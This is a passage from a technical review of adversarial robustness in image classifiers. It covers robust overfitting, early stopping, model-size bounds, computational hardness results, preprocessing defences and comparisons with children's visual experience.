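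| Dataset | Attack limit | Robust test error, best checkpoint | Robust test error, end of training | Cost of training on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 points |

The ImageNet run continued training from a published robust model, and its test error fluctuated widely near the end, so the 22.8 points are a rough figure. Still, robust overfitting occurred even though ImageNet's training set is about 25 times the size of CIFAR-10's.

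The problem does not show up in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, clean test error fell from 13.9% to 13.4%, while robust test error rose by 8.2 points. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) examines test images on which a network resists attacks at its best checkpoint but not at the end of training. The final network still classifies most of them correctly without an attack. The paper attributes the lost robustness to memorized noise in the training images, which an attacker can exploit. The decline is much milder at an attack strength of 2/255 than at 8/255, according to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025).

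The usual remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the checkpoint that does best on images held out from training. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 images and got a robust test error of 46.9% with a smaller network, almost the same as the 46.7% of its best checkpoint. They also tried penalizing large weights, masking parts of the images, and blending pairs of images, but none of these clearly beat early stopping. Only extra data did. With 500,000 additional photographs, the best checkpoint had an error of 40.2%.

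### Training error in different settings

The best checkpoint comes before the network has fully fitted its training images, so robust training error at that point can be high. The next table splits robust test error into training error and the generalization gap. The CIFAR-10 figures come from Stutz and colleagues, who trained the ResNet-18s themselves and took the early-stopped models from RobustBench. The Restricted ImageNet figures come from Yang and colleagues, who used a ten-step PGD attack with a perturbation limit of 0.005.

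| Setting | Robust test error | Robust training error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, end of training** | | | |
| Adversarial training | 62.8% | 10.7% | 52.1 points |
| TRADES | 56.7% | 15.8% | 40.9 points |
| Adversarial training with AutoAugment | 54.0% | 47.9% | 6.1 points |
| Adversarial training with 500,000 extra photographs | 48.9% | 43.2% | 5.7 points |
| **CIFAR-10, published models, early stopping** | | | |
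| Adversarial training | 49.2% | 36.3% | 12.9 points |
| TRADES | 46.4% | 33.6% | 12.8 points |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 43.9% | 16.5% | 27.4 points |
| Carmon and colleagues, 500,000 extra photographs | 40.8% | 19.2% | 21.6 points |
| **Restricted ImageNet** | | | |
| Adversarial training | 17.75% | 9.52% | 8.23 points |
| TRADES | 17.87% | 12.56% | 5.31 points |

AutoAugment distorts the training images, for example by shifting them a long way. Adversarial weight perturbation also disturbs the network's parameters during training. Each CIFAR-10 error is measured on 1,000 images and has a standard error of up to about 1.6 points, so small differences between rows mean little. For the runs with extra photographs, the training error covers only original CIFAR-10 images.

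An attacker can fool the early-stopped TRADES model on a third of its training images, and training error makes up almost three-quarters of its test error. These figures seem to support the objection, but some of the training error is still an indirect result of having too few images. The network did not necessarily lack the ability to fit the images it got wrong. When Stutz and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with TRADES to the end, training error fell to 15.8%, while test error rose from 53.4% at the best checkpoint to 56.7%. Early stopping leaves some training images unfitted because fitting them would raise test error.

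The model from Carmon and colleagues fits this explanation. It used the TRADES loss with ten times as many additional images, and had lower test and training errors than the original TRADES model. More data may have let the network fit its training images more closely before it began to overfit. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The earlier dropout experiment showed that the gap between training and test error can shrink without new photographs. AutoAugment nearly closed the gap, mostly by raising training error. Its best checkpoint had a test error of 53.5%, only about a point lower than the 54.6% from plain adversarial training with early stopping.

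On Restricted ImageNet, the error rate on training images is more than half the error rate on test images, and the two differ by only 5 to 8 points. More training images might therefore bring only a modest improvement. These figures do not carry over to full ImageNet at 4/255, because the attack limit here is just over one brightness step out of 255 and the classes are broad.

### Why the split changes as the dataset grows

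Adding data tends to raise training error and lower test error, because a network can no longer rely on quirks of individual images, such as an unusual patch of sky behind one ship. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) adversarially trained networks on 1,000, 3,000, 9,000, 27,000 and all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. As the training set grew, robust training accuracy fell and robust test accuracy rose, with no sign of levelling off. On MNIST, both had levelled off by 27,000 images.

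A simple sketch shows how misleading a single split can be. Suppose that a network of fixed design can reach a robust error of 25% at best, and that its errors approach this value with the square root of the number of images. With *m* as the size of the training set in multiples of 50,000, let

$$E_{\text{test}} = 25 + \frac{30}{\sqrt{m}}, \qquad E_{\text{train}} = 25 - \frac{20}{\sqrt{m}}$$

These numbers are invented, but the shape matches the trends that Ding and colleagues found.

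| Training images | Robust test error | Robust training error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 55% | 5% | 50 points |
| 200,000 | 40% | 15% | 25 points |
| 800,000 | 32.5% | 20% | 12.5 points |
| 5 million | 28% | 23% | 5 points |
| Unlimited | 25% | 25% | 0 points |

More data removes 30 of the 55 points of test error in the first row. The gap between training and test error in that row is 50 points, but 20 of those points close because training error rises. Someone who measured only that row might therefore expect more data to remove all 50. By 5 million images, more data has already removed 27 points of test error. Training error makes up most of what remains, so someone who measured only that row might wrongly conclude that data had never been the problem.

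The ResNet-18 results show the same effect. With 500,000 extra photographs, the gap between training and test error at the end of training shrank by 46.4 points, from 52.1 to 5.7. Test error fell by only 13.9 points, and the other 32.5 came from higher training error. Early stopping alone would have lowered test error by 8.2 points, so the 13.9 figure overstates the benefit of the photographs.

A split can also understate how much data could help. In the sketch, the network always fits its training images as well as the design allows, so training error never exceeds the 25% limit. In practice, regularization or early stopping can prevent such a close fit and push training error above the limit. A network's training error therefore doesn't set a minimum for the test error that similar networks can reach. The AutoAugment network had a training error of 47.9%, but a closely related 18-layer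 network, trained for longer with 100 million synthetic images, had a robust test error of 41.5%.

### Training on each image only once

With enough synthetic images, a network never needs to see the same one twice. Bartoldson and colleagues trained the networks behind their scaling laws this way, with rare exceptions, on up to 100 million images each. In such a run, every batch is new to the network when it arrives. The error on a batch just before the network learns from it is therefore an estimate of the error on fresh images from the same generator. Learning from an image once leaves little chance to memorize it, so training error and error on fresh images are nearly equal. What remains of the gap is the mismatch between synthetic and real images:

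$$E_{\text{real test}} = E_{\text{fresh synthetic}} + \big(E_{\text{real test}} - E_{\text{fresh synthetic}}\big)$$

The record-setting convolutional network is an imperfect example, because it trained on one CIFAR-10 photograph for every seven synthetic images. It processed 500 million images, counting repeats. If that figure includes the photographs, the network saw each one about 1,250 times, but each of its 300 million synthetic images about one and a half times. It may have memorized many of the photographs while remaining easy to fool on the synthetic images.

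Bartoldson and colleagues also trained a network entirely on synthetic images. Its robust accuracy was 71.7%, so its robust error was 28.3%, of which only 6.7 points came from images it gets wrong without an attack. Its robust error on fresh synthetic images is not known but can be roughly estimated. When Gowal and colleagues used an older diffusion model, robust accuracy on generated and real test images differed by less than six points. If the difference were six points here, the error on fresh synthetic images would still be about 22%. Most of the error would therefore remain even though the gap between seen and unseen synthetic images would be close to zero.

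A small gap between training and test error after a single pass over the data does not prove that data has stopped being the limit. A single pass over just 1,000 images would also leave almost no gap, because the network would have learned very little about any of them. The gap is an upper bound on the gain from more data only if training finds the best possible fit to its images, and a single pass does not.

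Single-pass training also can't separate the effect of more data from that of more training steps, because every new image adds to both. With the batch size of 2,048 that Bartoldson and colleagues used for their larger datasets, 100 million images give about 49,000 parameter updates, and 200 million give about 98,000. Their formula for the loss contains a term that shrinks as the number of images grows, but that decrease could come from the new images themselves or just from the extra updates.

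The effects of more data and longer training can only be separated by repeating images, as Wang and colleagues did with a WideResNet-28-10. Using 50 million synthetic images instead of 5 million for the same length of training added only 0.8 points, while training six times as long on a fixed set of 20 million added 3.6. In a single-pass experiment at that scale, most of the apparent benefit of more data probably comes from additional training. Larger networks might benefit more from new images, since they can memorize repeated ones more easily.

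### Finding the source of the remaining training error

Robust training error can have several causes, and researchers can't distinguish them from a single measurement. But each cause should produce a different result when researchers change one part of the training and keep the images fixed.

If robust training error is high because the network is too small, a larger network trained just as thoroughly should lower it. Mądry and colleagues found that the adversarial training loss fell as they enlarged their networks, as theorems on model size predict. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020) notes that adversarial training can fail to converge on a small network that still learns well under ordinary training. But fitting the training images better may not help on new ones. When Ding and colleagues widened their CIFAR-10 networks, robust training accuracy kept rising, while robust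 test accuracy stopped improving at a moderate width. This suggests that a lack of data, rather than network size, was limiting test accuracy by then, although size still limited training accuracy. Rice and colleagues found that the best test error kept falling with width, so when size stops helping probably depends on the training method.

If the training errors came from imperfect optimization instead, longer training or a better algorithm would lower the same network's error on the same images. The vision transformer that holds the CIFAR-10 record gained 2.8 points of test accuracy when Wu and colleagues trained it five times as long. This suggests that optimization was unfinished, although test accuracy is only indirect evidence. The attack used in training can also be too weak, in which case a stronger attack should reveal more errors on the training images. Stutz and colleagues found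 that training error was 2 to 4 points higher under AutoAttack than under PGD for the published models above, and 8 points higher for one other model.

The training objective may also be at fault. In ordinary adversarial training, the attacker raises the training loss, which only approximates the number of mistakes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* instead has the attacker maximize the margin by which a wrong class beats the right one, and reports that this eliminates robust overfitting. If so, the decline late in training can be avoided even with only 50,000 images, but avoiding it does not necessarily improve the best checkpoint.

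To check whether regularization causes training error, researchers can weaken or remove it and see whether the error falls. In an experiment by Prach and Lampert, a network restricted to the first 16 principal components was provably robust on 64% of the training images with random cropping and similar alterations, and on 97% without them. Stutz and colleagues gave random labels to 30% of the images in each batch, which raised training error from 10.7% to 30.0% but lowered the final test error from 62.8% to 56.2%. Such training error is a side effect of a method that limits overfitting, and more data might make the method unnecessary.

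Finally, an attack may change a training image so much that its label is no longer right. Researchers can check this by showing people the attacked images. If this is the cause, the network's errors should be concentrated on images that people also assign to another class, and should persist with larger networks and longer training. Bartoldson and colleagues report preliminary signs that attacks during training create such images.

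A related problem is that the useful signal in some images is weaker than the attack. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) analyses a simple model in which adding such images to the training set raises clean accuracy on similar test images but lowers robust accuracy. Training on more of these images could therefore make a network less robust.

A network can reach a low training error even when some labels are wrong, because it can memorize the label of each photograph after seeing it hundreds of times. The GeLU network's 3.2% training error suggests such memorization. In single-pass training, the network sees each photograph only once, so wrong labels should contribute more to the measured training error.

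## Model size, computation and built-in knowledge as other limits

A network can remain easy to fool because it is too small, because training has not found the best fit, or because it lacks useful assumptions about images. Any of these problems can be mistaken for a shortage of data, because in each case the network does badly with the images it has.

### A lower bound on model size

The output of a robust network has to change slowly as its input changes. The Lipschitz constant measures how fast it can change: it is the largest ratio, anywhere in the input space, between a change in the output and the change in the input that caused it. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower bound on this constant, which they call the law of robustness. Suppose that there are *n* training examples with *d* input values each, and that the labels are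 noisy, so that even a perfect predictor has an average squared error of σ². Then, with high probability, every function *f* in a family with *p* parameters whose average squared training error is at most σ² − κ satisfies

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\kappa}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

up to constants and logarithmic factors. Fitting *n* labels at all takes about *n* parameters. Fitting them with a Lipschitz constant that stays fixed as the data grow takes about *nd*.

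The proof assumes isoperimetry, a property of Gaussian clouds and spheres in high dimensions. Under this assumption, a function with a small Lipschitz constant *L* takes nearly the same value on almost every input, so it can rarely be near +1 on some inputs and near −1 on others. If the *n* labels are random, each +1 or −1, the probability that the function fits them all is at most about exp(−*nd*/*L*²). A family with *p* parameters behaves like a list of roughly *e*^*p* functions, up to a logarithmic factor in the exponent. For the list to contain a function that fits, *p* has to be at least about *nd*/*L*².

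The table applies this rule to several training sets. Images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels, so the last column replaces *d* with an effective dimension of 10 for MNIST and 40 for the others. Bubeck and Sellke cite estimates close to these for MNIST and ImageNet, but the value for CIFAR-10 is an assumption.

| Training set | Images, *n* | Values per image, *d* | *nd* | *n* times effective dimension |
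|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 784 | 47 million | 0.6 million |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 3,072 | 154 million | 2 million |
| ImageNet | 1.2 million | 150,528 | 181 billion | 48 million |
| Synthetic CIFAR-10 images | 300 million | 3,072 | 922 billion | 12 billion |

For CIFAR-10, *nd* falls between the parameter counts of WideResNet-28-10 (36 million) and WideResNet-70-16 (267 million). For 300 million images, *nd* is over 3,000 times the larger network's parameter count. If the network stays the same while the training set grows from 50,000 to 300 million images, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant rises by a factor of √6,000, or about 77. Taken literally, this would mean that huge training sets make networks much more fragile, which is the opposite of what happens in adversarial training.

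The contradiction disappears because real training does not meet the theorem's conditions. The most important condition is that the function fits its training labels more closely than the noise should allow, which means memorizing some of the noise. A network trained on each of 300 million images only once or twice has little chance to memorize noise. Bubeck and Sellke point out that the theorem's conclusion also need not hold when training is stopped early, and that the experiments of Rice and colleagues are consistent with this.

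The other conditions are also doubtful for photographs. Nobody knows whether photographs satisfy isoperimetry, and *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) concludes that for general distributions a number of parameters proportional to *n* may be enough. The law also concerns Euclidean distance and the function's steepest point anywhere in the input space, while robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 depends on l-infinity perturbations of actual images. Stutz and colleagues' ResNet-18 resisted attacks on almost 90% of its training images with only about 11 million parameters.

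Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with the MNIST networks of Mądry and colleagues, though they called the comparison highly speculative. In those networks, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. If MNIST has an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law predicts 1 to 10 million parameters. For ImageNet they predicted 10 to 100 billion, far more than robust networks had at the time. They suggested that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet simply because networks were too small.

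That prediction depends heavily on its inputs. It uses 14 million images and an effective dimension in the thousands, but the usual training set has only 1.2 million images. With the smaller training set and an effective dimension of 40, the prediction is 48 million parameters, which many existing networks exceed. A range from 48 million to 100 billion is too wide to determine whether any particular network is large enough.

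Even a large enough network may not be robust on new images. To show that their bound is nearly tight, Bubeck and Sellke constructed a function that places a smooth bump at each training input, with a height equal to the label. The function fits the training set smoothly and needs only *n*(*d* + 1) parameters to store the *n* inputs and their labels, but it outputs zero on any new input that is not close to a training input.

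More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, put a number on this problem. If *R* is the average squared error on unmodified training examples, ρ the attack radius and *L* the Lipschitz constant, the gap between robust test and training error (as squared errors) is at least

$$\sigma^{2}-\big(\sqrt{R}+L\rho\big)^{2}$$

With σ² = 0.25, *R* = 0.04 and *L*ρ = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.16, because no function can have an expected squared error below σ² on new examples, however smoothly it fits the training examples.

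### Tasks that need an exponentially large network

Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) proved in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* that a network with roughly *nd* parameters can robustly fit any *n* training examples of dimension *d* whose classes are far enough apart. They also constructed tasks in which robust accuracy on new inputs requires a number of parameters that grows exponentially with *d*, even though a flat boundary separates the classes perfectly.

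The construction starts with a grid of points that share the same last coordinate, 1/2. Each point gets an arbitrary label, and its last coordinate moves slightly up for one class and slightly down for the other. Without an attacker, a classifier only needs to check whether the last coordinate is above 1/2. But an attacker can erase that difference, so a robust classifier has to store the label of every grid point separately. If the grid spacing is just over twice an attack limit of 8/255, each of the other coordinates can take 15 values. With 3,072 coordinates, there are 15^3,071 grid points, and a network of realistic size can represent only a tiny fraction of the possible labellings.

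Li and colleagues conjecture that low robust test accuracy comes from the limited expressive power of networks rather than the training algorithms. Their construction supports this only weakly, because it makes data just as scarce as expressive power. The labels follow no pattern, so a learner would have to see most of the grid points to be robust, and no feasible dataset contains 15^3,071 examples. The construction therefore cannot show whether limited expressive power or limited data matters in practice.

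Photographs are also much more regular than this grid. If the data lie on a curved surface with only *k* dimensions, the required network size is exponential in roughly *k* instead of *d*, though again only in the worst case. Li and colleagues also proved that, for some well-separated classes, a network must be exponentially large to be accurate even on unperturbed inputs. Networks of ordinary size classify unperturbed photographs very well, so photographs are evidently far from the worst case.

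### Larger networks on the same images

Experiments give more direct evidence that model size matters. In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) adversarially trained networks of increasing depth on ImageNet. The attacker could change each colour value by up to 16 steps and had to make the network predict one randomly chosen wrong class. This is harder than causing any error at all, so Xie and Yuille's robust accuracies are not comparable with those on RobustBench.

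With adversarial training, going from 152 to 338 layers raised robust accuracy by 2.4 points, and robust accuracy was still rising at 638 layers. The 638-layer network also had 6.1 points more clean accuracy than the 152-layer one. With ordinary training, going from 152 to 338 layers raised clean accuracy by only 0.5 points, and adding layers beyond about 200 made little difference. All the networks were trained on the same number of photographs, so at least part of the smaller networks' shortfall came from their size.

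A much smaller change to the network made a larger difference. Many networks use batch normalization, which rescales internal signals using their average and spread over a batch of images. When Xie and Yuille trained on a mixture of clean and attacked images, robust accuracy was 20.9% with shared normalization and 38.3% with separate normalization for each kind of image. Attacked images produce quite different internal signals from clean ones, so the pooled statistics apparently suited neither. Someone who saw only the 20.9% result could easily have concluded that ImageNet was too small.

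On CIFAR-10, by contrast, Ding and colleagues found that widening a network stopped helping on test images at a moderate width. The two results are compatible if a larger network needs more data to make use of its capacity. Runs with synthetic images point the same way, though not strongly. Replacing WideResNet-28-10 with WideResNet-70-16 added 2.2 points of robust accuracy when there were 1 million EDM images, and 3.5 points when there were 50 million. (The two runs with 50 million images differed somewhat in length.)

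Data and model size therefore have to grow together. A network of fixed size eventually becomes too small to fit a growing training set robustly, while enlarging the network without adding data can let it memorize its training images without becoming much more robust on others. The law of robustness suggests making model size proportional to the number of images, but its conditions don't hold, so the best ratio for a given computing budget has to be estimated from fitted scaling laws.

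### Enough examples but no efficient algorithm

Even when a dataset contains enough information to learn a robust classifier, finding one can take an unreasonable amount of time. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four possible reasons why known classifiers are vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too many examples, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has yet found the right algorithm. They argued against the explanation based on too few examples and showed that the one based on computation is possible.

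Their case against the second starts with a list of *M* candidate classifiers, one of which is robust for the task at hand. The learner counts how many training examples an attacker can fool each candidate on, and picks the candidate with the lowest count. If the best candidate is perfectly robust, reaching a robust error of δ takes on the order of

$$n\approx\frac{\log M}{\delta}$$

examples. Suppose that there is one candidate for every pattern of plus and minus signs over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. Then *M* is 2^3,072 and log *M* is about 2,100. For a robust error of 5%, the formula gives roughly 43,000 examples, before constant factors. But the learner would have to test 2^3,072 candidates, which no computer could do.

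The result applies less well to realistic images than this suggests. For images that a neural network could generate, log *M* grows roughly as the generator's number of weights times its number of layers. For a generator with 10 million weights and ten layers, log *M* is about 100 million, before dividing by δ. This is an upper bound, so far fewer images might be enough, but it does not show that 50,000 photographs are enough.

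For the third possibility, Bubeck and colleagues built a task around two distributions of a single number that are hard to tell apart by averages. A small version, which is easy to check by hand, uses these:

- **Class A:** −1 or +1, each with probability 1/2.
- **Class B:** 0 with probability 2/3, and −√3 or +√3 with probability 1/6 each.

Both classes have an average of 0, a variance of 1 and an average cube of 0, the same as a standard bell curve. Yet they never take the same value, so anyone who knows where to look can tell them apart even after a moderate perturbation. The average fourth power is 1 for class A and 3 for class B, but the actual construction uses distributions that match the bell curve on many more powers.

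The task places such numbers along several secret directions in a space of *d* dimensions and fills all the other directions with ordinary Gaussian noise. A classifier given the secret directions is accurate and very robust. The task also includes one extra coordinate that is 0 for one class and a small number for the other. This coordinate makes it easy to learn a classifier that is accurate on clean data, but an attacker can erase it.

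About *d* examples contain enough information to find the secret directions. But Bubeck and colleagues proved that statistical query algorithms, a broad class of algorithms that learn only from slightly inexact averages over the data, need exponentially many steps. Gradient descent belongs to this class because each update uses a gradient averaged over a batch. More data would make the averages more precise, but the result holds even when their error is exponentially small.

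*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extended the result beyond statistical queries. It describes a task that no efficient algorithm can learn robustly if a standard cryptographic assumption holds, even though there is a classifier for it that tolerates perturbations about as large as the examples themselves.

These results prove that a learner can have enough examples and still fail to find a robust classifier, so the lack of a known robust classifier does not imply too few examples. They do not show that robustly classifying photographs is computationally hard. No efficient statistical query algorithm can find a robust classifier that does even slightly better than guessing on the constructed task, whereas gradient descent reaches about 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn called hardness for natural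 distributions the most important open question for their thesis.

A milder form of the problem clearly occurs with images, since direct adversarial training on the CIFAR-10 photographs gives weaker results than an indirect method that uses a diffusion model and starts from the same photographs. The indirect method takes far more computation but is still practical, so the weaker results of direct training suggest that nobody had found the right algorithm, not that the task is intractable.

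### Binary pixels and thresholding

A learner can also need fewer examples because its design already contains part of the answer. Schmidt and colleagues showed this with a second data model. In their first, which was Gaussian, robust learning takes far more examples than standard learning, whatever the algorithm. In the second, every pixel is −1 or +1. The two classes have templates that are negatives of each other, and each pixel of an image matches its class template with probability 1/2 + τ.

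One example is again enough for an accurate linear classifier, but a robust one needs many more, a number that grows roughly as ε²*d*/log *d*. One example is enough for robust accuracy too if the classifier first applies a threshold that sets every positive pixel to +1 and every negative pixel to −1. An attacker who moves each pixel by less than 1 cannot change its sign, so the threshold restores the original image exactly.

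For example, suppose images have 784 pixels, as in MNIST, and τ is 0.15, so each pixel agrees with its template 65% of the time. A linear classifier that uses one training image as its weights has an average score of about 71 on a new image, with a standard deviation of about 27. An attacker who moves every pixel by ε lowers the score by 784ε. The table gives typical accuracies.

| Classifier | No attack | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.9 |
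|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, one training image | 99.6% | 38% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Linear, template known exactly | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 50% | 0% |
| Threshold, then linear, one training image | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |

At ε = 0.2, the linear classifier fails with one image but would succeed with more. At ε = 0.3, it would do no better than chance even with unlimited data, while the classifier with the threshold still needs only one image. Anyone who tested only linear classifiers at ε = 0.2 would conclude that the dataset was too small.

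Schmidt and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, whose pixels are mostly close to black or white. They replaced the first layer of a convolutional network with a fixed layer that applies two thresholds. The network then needed significantly fewer training images to reach good robust accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack. At a perturbation limit of 0.1, it came close to the best published results of the time with no other change to the architecture or the training. The original network could have learned the same thresholds, so the fixed layer only removed the need to learn them from examples.

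On CIFAR-10, thresholding made no significant difference. The images' pixels take many intermediate values, so rounding them would remove information about the objects along with the perturbation. Built-in knowledge helps only if it is true of the data, and nobody has found a rule for colour photographs as simple and powerful as thresholding.

### Noise and filtering before classification

Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) try to supply such a rule for photographs in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*. Before an image reaches the network, they add random noise to every colour value, with a standard deviation of about 46 brightness steps out of 255, and then apply a bilateral filter many times. The filter averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour, which smooths out small variations but preserves edges. Using it builds in the assumption that fine texture matters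 less than shape. They process images this way both during adversarial training and when the network classifies.

Their largest network, WideResNet-82-12, had 74.32% robust accuracy under standard AutoAttack, which they describe as second on RobustBench by that measure. According to the abstract, it used about 15% as much training data as the leading defences. That roughly matches the number of distinct synthetic images, which was 50 million compared with 300 million for the best listed model. The saving is smaller if repeated uses of the same image are counted, because the network trained for 3,000 epochs and the best listed model for 10,000.

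Random noise changes the gradient each time an attacker computes it, so a standard attack can fail even though a damaging perturbation exists. Researchers call this gradient masking. The usual remedy is to average the gradient over several random draws, and Stalder and colleagues ran a version of AutoAttack that does this.

| Network | Synthetic images | AutoAttack, no preprocessing | AutoAttack, with preprocessing | Averaged AutoAttack, with preprocessing |
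|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-4 | 1 million | 58.28% | 67.24% | 62.36% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 61.60% | 69.60% | 67.2% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 64.40% | 73.08% | 70.9% |
| WideResNet-82-12 | 50 million (150 million without preprocessing) | 71.41% | 74.32% | 73.00% |

The averaged attack lowers every result by 1.3 to 4.9 points. The largest network drops to 73.00%, below the 73.71% of the best model listed on RobustBench. RobustBench excludes defences that use randomness, so it would not list this method regardless of its score.

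Stalder and colleagues also wrote an attack tailored to their method. It computes gradients on filtered images without added noise, because they argue that the noise averages out to zero. That is not quite right, because the filter is non-linear, so the average of many filtered noisy copies differs from the filtered clean image. They ran this attack only on the two smaller architectures. The preprocessing still helped at the usual limit of 8/255, but it lost much of its advantage at larger perturbations, and Stalder and colleagues attribute that loss to gradient masking. A stronger tailored attack might lower the figures further, especially for the largest network.

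Low baselines also make the gains look larger than they are. Without preprocessing, the researchers' WideResNet-28-10 reached 64.40% with 20 million images, while Wang and colleagues had reported 67.31% for the same network, number of images and training length. The gain under the averaged attack falls from 6.5 points to 3.6 when measured against the higher figure.

If the results hold up, however, preprocessing saves a lot of data. With preprocessing and 1 million synthetic images, WideResNet-28-10 reached 67.2% in 400 epochs under the averaged attack. Without preprocessing, Wang and colleagues needed 20 million images and 1,600 epochs to reach 67.1%. The advantage shrinks for larger networks that train longer, and Stalder and colleagues suggest that such networks may learn similar transformations by themselves. If so, preprocessing would mainly replace the examples a network otherwise needs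 to learn that fine texture is unreliable.

### Too small for which learner

Whether a dataset is too small for robust learning depends on the learner. In the binary-pixel model, one image is too few for a linear classifier but enough for the same classifier with a threshold. In the task with secret directions, about *d* examples are enough for a learner with unlimited computing time, but no practical number is enough for gradient descent. A network can also be too small to use the images it already has, in which case collecting more would help little.

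The lower bound in the Gaussian model holds for every algorithm, but it assumes the learner has no prior knowledge of the class averages. On CIFAR-10, the best current learner reaches about 75% robust accuracy with the 50,000 photographs. No one knows whether the same photographs are enough for 90%, since a better learner might reach it.

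## What human vision shows about the need for data

People recognize cats and ships without studying millions of labelled pictures, and perturbations that defeat a network usually leave them unmoved. This seems to count against the claim that robustness takes a lot of data. Written out, the objection runs as follows:

1. People learn to recognize objects from far fewer labelled examples than networks do.
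2. People are robust to adversarial perturbations.
3. Robust recognition therefore does not need so many examples.

Both premises are less secure than they look, and the conclusion holds only for learners that share people's prior knowledge.

### How much a child has seen

Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, estimated children's visual experience from studies of sleep and eye movements. By the age of five, a child has been awake for about 99 million seconds. The eyes settle on a new point about 2.56 times a second, for a total of about 254 million fixations. Much of daily life looks the same from one moment to the next, so the researchers considered 10.6 to 84.8 million images a more reasonable range.

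These figures do not include labels, which a network in supervised training gets with every picture. The last two rows of the table therefore use invented rates for how often someone names an object the child is looking at.

| What is counted | Total by age five | Compared with the 50,000 photographs of CIFAR-10 | Compared with 300 million synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixations | 254 million | 5,100 times as many | 85% as many |
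| Waking seconds | 99 million | 2,000 times as many | 33% as many |
| A new image about every nine seconds | 10.6 million | 210 times as many | 3.5% as many |
| One named object per waking minute | 1.7 million | 33 times as many | 0.6% as many |
| One named object per waking hour | 28,000 | about half as many | 0.01% as many |

The first premise is plausible for labels but doubtful for images. A network trained only on CIFAR-10 learns from 50,000 tiny photographs, vastly fewer images than a five-year-old has seen by any count. Only the largest training sets exceed a child's experience, and the margin depends on the unit used to measure it.

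Raw counts also don't show how repetitive the experience is. Huber and colleagues cite recordings from head-mounted cameras in which toddlers saw very few objects of each kind, but saw them very often. A child may see the family cat thousands of times but see only a handful of other cats.

Huber and colleagues studied when robustness develops by showing 94 children aged 4 to 15 and six adults photographs with random black and white pixels or warped contours. Relative to their accuracy on undistorted pictures, the four- to six-year-olds were almost as robust as the adults and did better than networks trained on the 1.3 million photographs of ImageNet.

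Networks trained on more images caught up. One trained on 14 million images was about as robust as children of six or seven, who have seen a similar number if they see a new one about every nine seconds. But the network was trained on each image 30 times, or 420 million presentations in total. At roughly one image a second, children of about that age have seen 85 to 135 million. The network therefore needed about as much data as the children, or three to five times as much if repeats count.

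### Networks trained on what a child might see

A more direct comparison gives networks the same kind of input as people. Orhan (2021), in *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need*, trained networks without labels on 1,301 hours of video, much of it from head-mounted cameras, including some worn by three young children. He then trained them further on a few labelled ImageNet photographs and extrapolated how much video they would need to match people. The target was 90% top-5 accuracy, meaning the right class is among the network's five best guesses for 90% of images.

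He used two training methods. In temporal classification, the network learns to identify which short stretch of video a frame came from. In DINO, it learns to give the same description to different altered copies of a frame.

| Labelled ImageNet photographs | Video needed with temporal classification | Video needed with DINO |
|---|---|---|
| About 13,000 (1%) | 0.9 million years | 1.4 billion years |
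| About 26,000 (2%) | 6,400 years | 2.3 million years |
| All 1.3 million, used to train only a final layer | 3.9 years | 1,000 years |

Another 13,000 labels cut the estimate by a factor of about 140 for one method and 600 for the other. Because accuracy rose only with the logarithm of the amount of video, a small gain in accuracy from labels replaces an enormous amount of video. The logarithmic relationship also makes the estimates very imprecise. The 95% interval for the estimate of 1.4 billion years runs from 30 million to 300 billion years, and all of these figures extrapolate from 54 days of video.

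Two years later, Orhan reached a very different answer by changing the networks as well as the data. *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity* (Orhan, 2023) used almost 5,000 hours of video, networks of up to 633 million parameters and images of up to 476 pixels per side. Orhan projected from the fitted trends that 2.3 years of video would be enough for a network with 2.5 billion parameters and images of 952 pixels per side, given labels for 2% of ImageNet. With small networks and low resolution, the estimate was still 1 to 100 million years.

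The same experience can look far from adequate or nearly sufficient, depending on the network that learns from it. However, the projection extrapolates far beyond the evidence, since the best network Orhan trained had 71.4% top-5 accuracy and the projected one had 93.6%.

Nearly matching people on distorted pictures would take more. With 14.2 years of video and 15.8 billion parameters, the networks are projected to reach an accuracy of 70.6%, slightly below the human average of 72.3%. A five-year-old has been awake for only about 3.2 years, yet Huber and colleagues found that children of about five are nearly as robust as adults. Children therefore seem to use their experience more efficiently than these networks would.

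None of these studies used adversarial perturbations. A learner can cope well with random noise and still fail when someone chooses the worst possible change to the input, so the comparisons are weak evidence of how much data adversarial robustness requires.

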